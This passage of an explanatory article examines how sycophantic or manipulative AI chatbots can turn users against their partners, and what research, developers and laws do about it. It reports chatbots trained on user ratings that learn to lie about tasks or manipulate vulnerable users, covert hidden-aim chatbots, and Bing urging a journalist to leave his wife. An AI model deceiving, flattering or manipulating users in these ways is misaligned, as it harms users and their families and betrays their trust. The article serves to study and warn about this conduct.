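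Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from that data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about its success and began talking users out of booking instead.

This was an early laboratory result with a model that is now old. It shows that training on user ratings can produce targeted manipulation, not that any company's chatbot has learned it. The researchers also set up the simulated users to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users doing the same would be enough to produce manipulation, but they did not test real users.

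No direct replication seems to have appeared, though later evidence supports parts of the argument. The GPT-4o update suggests that thumbs-up ratings can help make a real product more sycophantic. Claude users also gave a thumbs up more often to conversations that risked distorting their judgement than to conversations in general. Neither finding shows a chatbot picking out vulnerable people. OpenAI described the update as more sycophantic in general, and that was easier to notice than misbehaviour with one user in fifty would have been.

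### Hearing only one partner

Even a chatbot that doesn't tend to flatter has only Tom's account of Anna, so it can at most decline to judge or ask him to check what he has written.

Sycophancy makes a chatbot less likely to bring up the other person's side. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the supportive AI mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than the critical AI did. A chatbot can also flatter someone by contradicting them. If Tom writes that he may have been unfair to Anna, it can tell him that he did nothing wrong.

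A longer account may make things worse, because Tom's additional details can all support his side. Anthropic says that a lot of one-sided detail from a user is one of the pressures that lead Claude to reply sycophantically. It also says that a conversation is harder to correct once it has started sycophantically, because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

Memory can carry that account into later conversations. Suppose Tom complains about Anna one bad evening, and the chatbot saves a note that she puts her colleagues before her husband. When he asks for help with her birthday present a month later, the chatbot still has that note as background information, even though he may have forgiven her by then.

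There is little direct evidence on how much a chatbot's memory matters. OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. In the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbot did not remember earlier conversations, so the trial could not show what happens when a chatbot remembers months of complaints about the same person.

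More context can also help a chatbot resist a user's framing. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older Claude model changed its answer when the user objected. A newer one said the messages weren't clingy but noted that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A chatbot that remembered Tom's kinder remarks about Anna could use them in the same way.

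### Companies that want attention

A company that profits from attention has a reason to keep Tom talking, though not necessarily to damage his marriage. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies "dark patterns" in chatbots, designs that steer people against their own interests or intentions. One type is replies that lead to longer, repeated or unintended use, and the manipulative farewells of some companion apps fit this description.

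It can be hard to establish whether a company intended these effects. If a company trains a chatbot by rewarding it for the time people spend with it, the chatbot might learn to criticise Anna because Tom stays longest when it does, even though nobody instructed it to turn him against her. But if the company discovered the pattern and kept it because it was profitable, the effect would no longer be accidental.

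Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy when it brings people back. But complaints, lawsuits and a loss of trust can also give developers reasons to reduce it. OpenAI withdrew an update that its trial users had liked.

### Scammers and abusive people

In a romance scam, someone pretends to love the target to get money. A chatbot could do much of the slow work of writing affectionate messages. Earlier experiments partly support this concern, since AI-written answers made people feel closer to a stranger and researchers could train even a small, openly available model to persuade. But those experiments did not involve fraud, and feeling closer to someone after fifteen minutes does not show that a person would give them their savings.

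The Washington-area husband sent large sums to a chatbot, but it is unclear who ran it or whether they set out to deceive him. A scammer would have reason to turn a target against a spouse, because the spouse might notice the missing money.

An abusive person could use a chatbot to influence a target or the people around them. In the closest case described so far, a woman's ex-boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her. If her allegations are true, the chatbot made his accusations look professional, but he chose the target and delivered the reports himself. He was trying to turn others against her rather than turn her against a partner.

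The experiments with covert instructions, including those by Akbulut and colleagues, show that a chatbot can pursue someone else's aim without the user knowing. None of these experiments measured whether people turned against a real partner. In the best publicly documented attempt, Bing tried to persuade Kevin Roose to leave his wife, apparently without anyone having planned it.

### Evidence, reach and trust

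The evidence that chatbots influence people unintentionally is stronger than the evidence for deliberate manipulation. Experiments separately support the claims that people's preferences lead to sycophantic replies and that those replies make users feel surer they are right. The GPT-4o update shows a similar process in a real product. The evidence for deliberate attacks on a relationship comes from short experiments on other topics and a few disputed or incomplete cases. Part of this difference may arise because people who manipulate others try not to leave a record.

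Unintended effects can also reach far more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, a change that damaged the relationship of one in 100,000 would affect 5,000 people. An abusive person may target just one person, but can draw on years of private knowledge, choose a vulnerable moment and try again after a failure.

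Tom already confides in his chatbot and has no particular reason to distrust it. A scammer has to earn that trust from scratch. An abusive partner or relative may already have it, or may have lost it, in which case the target might distrust any chatbot they recommended. A company that deliberately turned its users against their families would have access to many people who already trusted its chatbot, though its employees, training data and hidden instructions could expose it.

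The two routes can also combine. Someone who wants to harm a former partner can give a sycophantic chatbot a false account of her, and it may agree and restate his accusations in a psychologist's language. He might then believe the accusations more firmly, and the people he sends them to might mistake them for an independent opinion.

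## Which protections exist, and do they work?

General warnings that an AI was biased did not protect people in the autocomplete experiments. More specific warnings worked much better in one study.

### Marking manipulation during a chat

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics as they appear. The 488 American participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. Everyone used the same chatbot and sent it at least seven messages.

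After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). These participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might work on them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants saw an ordinary chat window.

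People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the hidden aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction (d = 0.50). People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

The interface also lowered trust in the chatbot. People who used it rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and saw its advice as more biased. Their willingness to act on the advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less. Belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used the interface.

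The distrust was justified in this experiment because the chatbot was manipulative. The researchers did not test the interface on an honest chatbot, so we don't know how often false alarms would put people off good advice. The 78% figure may also be too high. The interface told people what the chatbot was trying to make them believe, so some may have reported less change because they knew the researchers hoped for it. The study also had no group that got only the opening notice, so we don't know how much the tags added.

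The larger obstacle is that the interface relied on the chatbot's own plans. Before each reply, the chatbot had to decide whether to use a tactic and for which aim, and the interface displayed that decision. Two researchers who tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model's agreement with them was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11).

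For now, such an interface would need the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot, and a company that wanted to manipulate its users probably would not cooperate. The interface would also show little if Tom's chatbot habitually took his side, because there would be no hidden plan to reveal.

### Making replies less sycophantic

Another approach is to change the user's message before the chatbot answers it. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in how certain the user sounded, whether the claim was positive or negative, and whether it came from "I" or "the user". The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so they weren't testing their own company's product.

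GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the versions, and two language models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored higher by about 24% of the scale. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the replies were.

The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. The table, calculated from their published estimates, shows how much each one lowered the odds of a reply scoring above any given level.

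| Method | Fall in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Telling the model to turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Having a second model turn the statement into a question first | 81% |

The last method probably works best because the answering model never receives the user's opinion. Suppose Tom writes that he is convinced Anna doesn't care about him because she forgot his interview. The second model might pass this on as "Does forgetting a partner's job interview show a lack of care?" The answer is likely to be more balanced, but it may ignore that Tom is upset.

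The study used single messages on general topics, and its two scoring models gave considerably different ratings of how sycophantic replies were overall. Its results also seem to conflict with those of Choi and colleagues, who found that phrasing relationship problems as questions made no systematic difference. This is probably because Choi and colleagues' questions still described the user's feelings and situation, whereas those of Dubois and colleagues left the user out entirely. If so, Tom would gain little by rephrasing his complaint as a question unless he also left out his verdict on Anna.

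*SWAY* (2026) describes a method that leaves the original message unchanged and has the model consider both the user's assumption and its opposite before answering. This reduced sycophancy to near zero, while the model still responded to real evidence. Telling the model to ignore the user's premise worked less well, especially when the user sounded most committed. However, the method made one of the models, Claude Haiku, too inclined to disagree on two sets of questions.

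Developers can also change how models are trained. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, gave models separate rewards for qualities such as resisting pressure, staying consistent and being factually correct, because a single overall score could hide a weakness in any of them. On an existing test, this reduced models' tendency to adopt a user's suggested answer by up to 17 points, the best result across five models. However, it is easier to test whether a model adopts a suggested answer than whether it accepts a one-sided account of a marriage.

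These studies measured chatbots' replies, not their effects on people. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives a better idea of what users might gain. At the end, people who had used the neutral chatbot were only slightly more satisfied with their social lives than those who had used the sycophantic one. Removing sycophancy may therefore bring only a modest benefit on average, though it could matter more to someone who discusses the same quarrel every night.

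### What developers have changed

The most relevant figures on relationship advice come from Anthropic, which found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships. Anthropic then created artificial scenarios based on the ways users put pressure on Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

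Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue from those replies as if it had written them, which made it harder to avoid sycophancy. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

The test used only difficult cases, so the drop from 25% to 12.5% does not describe ordinary conversations. Anthropic used a Claude model to score the replies and acknowledges that other changes between the two versions may have contributed to the improvement.

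When a user asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer, according to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). OpenAI announced this rule without any figures on how well ChatGPT follows it. The rule would stop ChatGPT from telling Tom to leave Anna, but not necessarily from calling her selfish while helping him weigh the decision.

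In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced break reminders, which appear during long sessions and ask whether it is a good time to stop. Users can dismiss them by clicking "Keep chatting". OpenAI gave no results for these either. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but it does not correct what the chatbot has already told them.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut by about 80% the replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance, its term for an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. This was the company's own measurement of replies, so it does not show whether users became less attached.

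After withdrawing the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI also promised better testing before release and said it would treat personality problems in a model as a reason to block a launch, even if trial users liked the model. It later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Outsiders can't easily judge whether these tests work, because a successful test stops a bad model before the public sees it.

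GPT-4o itself remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it. OpenAI had planned to retire it in August 2025, but many users objected.

Their objections fit the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 54.6% of people offered three styles of chatbot chose the sycophantic one. The result did not depend on the topic or on which chatbot they tried first. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say theirs gave the most objective advice, so a setting for more critical replies could help those who already want them. It would do little for most other users, so the default style is important.

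A company can also promise not to profit from keeping people talking. OpenAI says it intends to train its models to benefit users, not to raise revenue or to increase time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders would need access to its training goals to check this.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of these conditions are met:

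1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a company secretly instructs Tom's chatbot to isolate him from Anna, and the chatbot invents evidence of an affair. If Tom files for divorce because of it, the ban could well apply, because the evidence is deceptive, divorce is a decision, and the harm to Anna counts as well as the harm to Tom. An authority would still have to show that Tom would not have filed anyway, which is as hard in law as in research.

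If Tom only becomes colder towards Anna, the ban is much less likely to apply, because a change in feeling is not a decision and an unhappy month may not count as significant harm.

Ordinary sycophancy is the most doubtful case. The law covers effects as well as aims, so the company doesn't need to have intended the harm. But lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot that learned to agree with people uses a "purposefully manipulative" technique. A company could also argue that sympathetic replies to a one-sided story don't appreciably impair anyone's judgement.

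A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, and the vulnerabilities it lists do not include anger at a spouse.

Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act gives Anna no right to compensation, so she would have to claim it under other laws.

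### Companion chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

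California's law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

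These rules may help in an emergency, but neither law directly restricts what a chatbot can tell an adult about a spouse. The notices are also unlikely to make people more sceptical of a chatbot's opinion. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling replies as AI-written made no clear difference to their influence, and Tom already knows he is talking to a computer program.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address relationships more directly. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 prohibited services that damage users' relationships with other people, and emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health. It also barred companies from designing services to replace human contact, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ. A ban on damaging relationships would also be hard to apply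 without a way to tell a damaging reply from an honest one.

Enforcement against companion apps has relied partly on older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million over its handling of personal data and its failure to check users' ages. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, but the inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. No regulator appears to have penalised a company for a chatbot that damaged a marriage.

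### What a user can do

The easiest step is to ask a question without stating your own conclusion. Instead of writing that Anna obviously doesn't care, Tom could ask why someone might forget a partner's interview. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a public summary of the experiments by Dubois and colleagues, recommends asking whether something is true rather than stating a belief. Some people already do this, including one user in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) who describes asking open questions without hinting at a preferred answer. The evidence that this works is moderate for general questions and mixed for relationship problems.

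Tom could also ask the chatbot to make the best case for Anna, but its account of her side would be a guess, and he would still need to ask her. *SWAY* suggests that considering the opposite assumption makes replies less sycophantic, but nobody has tested whether asking for a partner's perspective improves a marriage. In the experiment with the tactic-marking interface, people asked for another perspective in only 5.5% of their messages. Those who made this or similar requests more often changed their beliefs slightly less. But the link was weak and disappeared in one of the researchers' checks, and people who are hard to persuade may make more such requests.

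Another check is to start a new chat and describe the same quarrel from Anna's side. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that researchers have found that changing the pronouns or tone of a dispute can reverse a model's verdict. If the chatbot sides with the writer in both chats, its verdict is weak evidence of who is right. A new chat may also help because sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, as Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told the magazine. Even if the two verdicts match, both could be wrong because the two descriptions left out the same facts.

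Tom can think about Anna's side without a chatbot. In the trial of the relationship chatbot Amanda, people who wrote about their conflict from a neutral third party's viewpoint also reported improvements. Some of those conflicts might have eased anyway, but the exercise is free and seems unlikely to do harm in an ordinary disagreement.

Before doing anything hard to undo, Tom should check the chatbot's claims with someone who has other information. ChatGPT told one man going through a divorce that a purchase was manipulative, but within a day his lawyer told him it was fine. That is a single case, but a lawyer can check a legal claim, and Anna can say whether she knew the interview date.

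### What a worried spouse can do

No experiment has tested how to help a partner who is under a chatbot's influence. The interface study suggests that pointing to a particular sentence might work better for Anna than warning Tom that chatbots are biased. If he is willing to show her the conversation, she could point out where the chatbot's reply was based on the assumption that she knew about the interview. That would supply the missing fact as well as question the conclusion. This is a guess based on an experiment with strangers, and Tom may trust a neutral display more than the person he is angry with.

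She may also find that the chatbot argues back. In one of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied, a user presented evidence against a false belief, and the chatbot dismissed it. A counsellor who hears both partners may have a better chance. In one of the Indian divorce cases, a couple discovered through counselling that the supposed lover was a chatbot, but a few successes don't show how often counselling works.

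These steps are for ordinary conflicts. Someone who is afraid of their partner should talk to a domestic abuse service before trying to see the partner's side or confronting them about a chatbot. If Tom stops sleeping, becomes certain that Anna is plotting against him and treats every explanation as proof, he needs a medical assessment, whether or not the chatbot caused it. If he threatens to hurt himself or Anna, she should get to safety and call emergency services.
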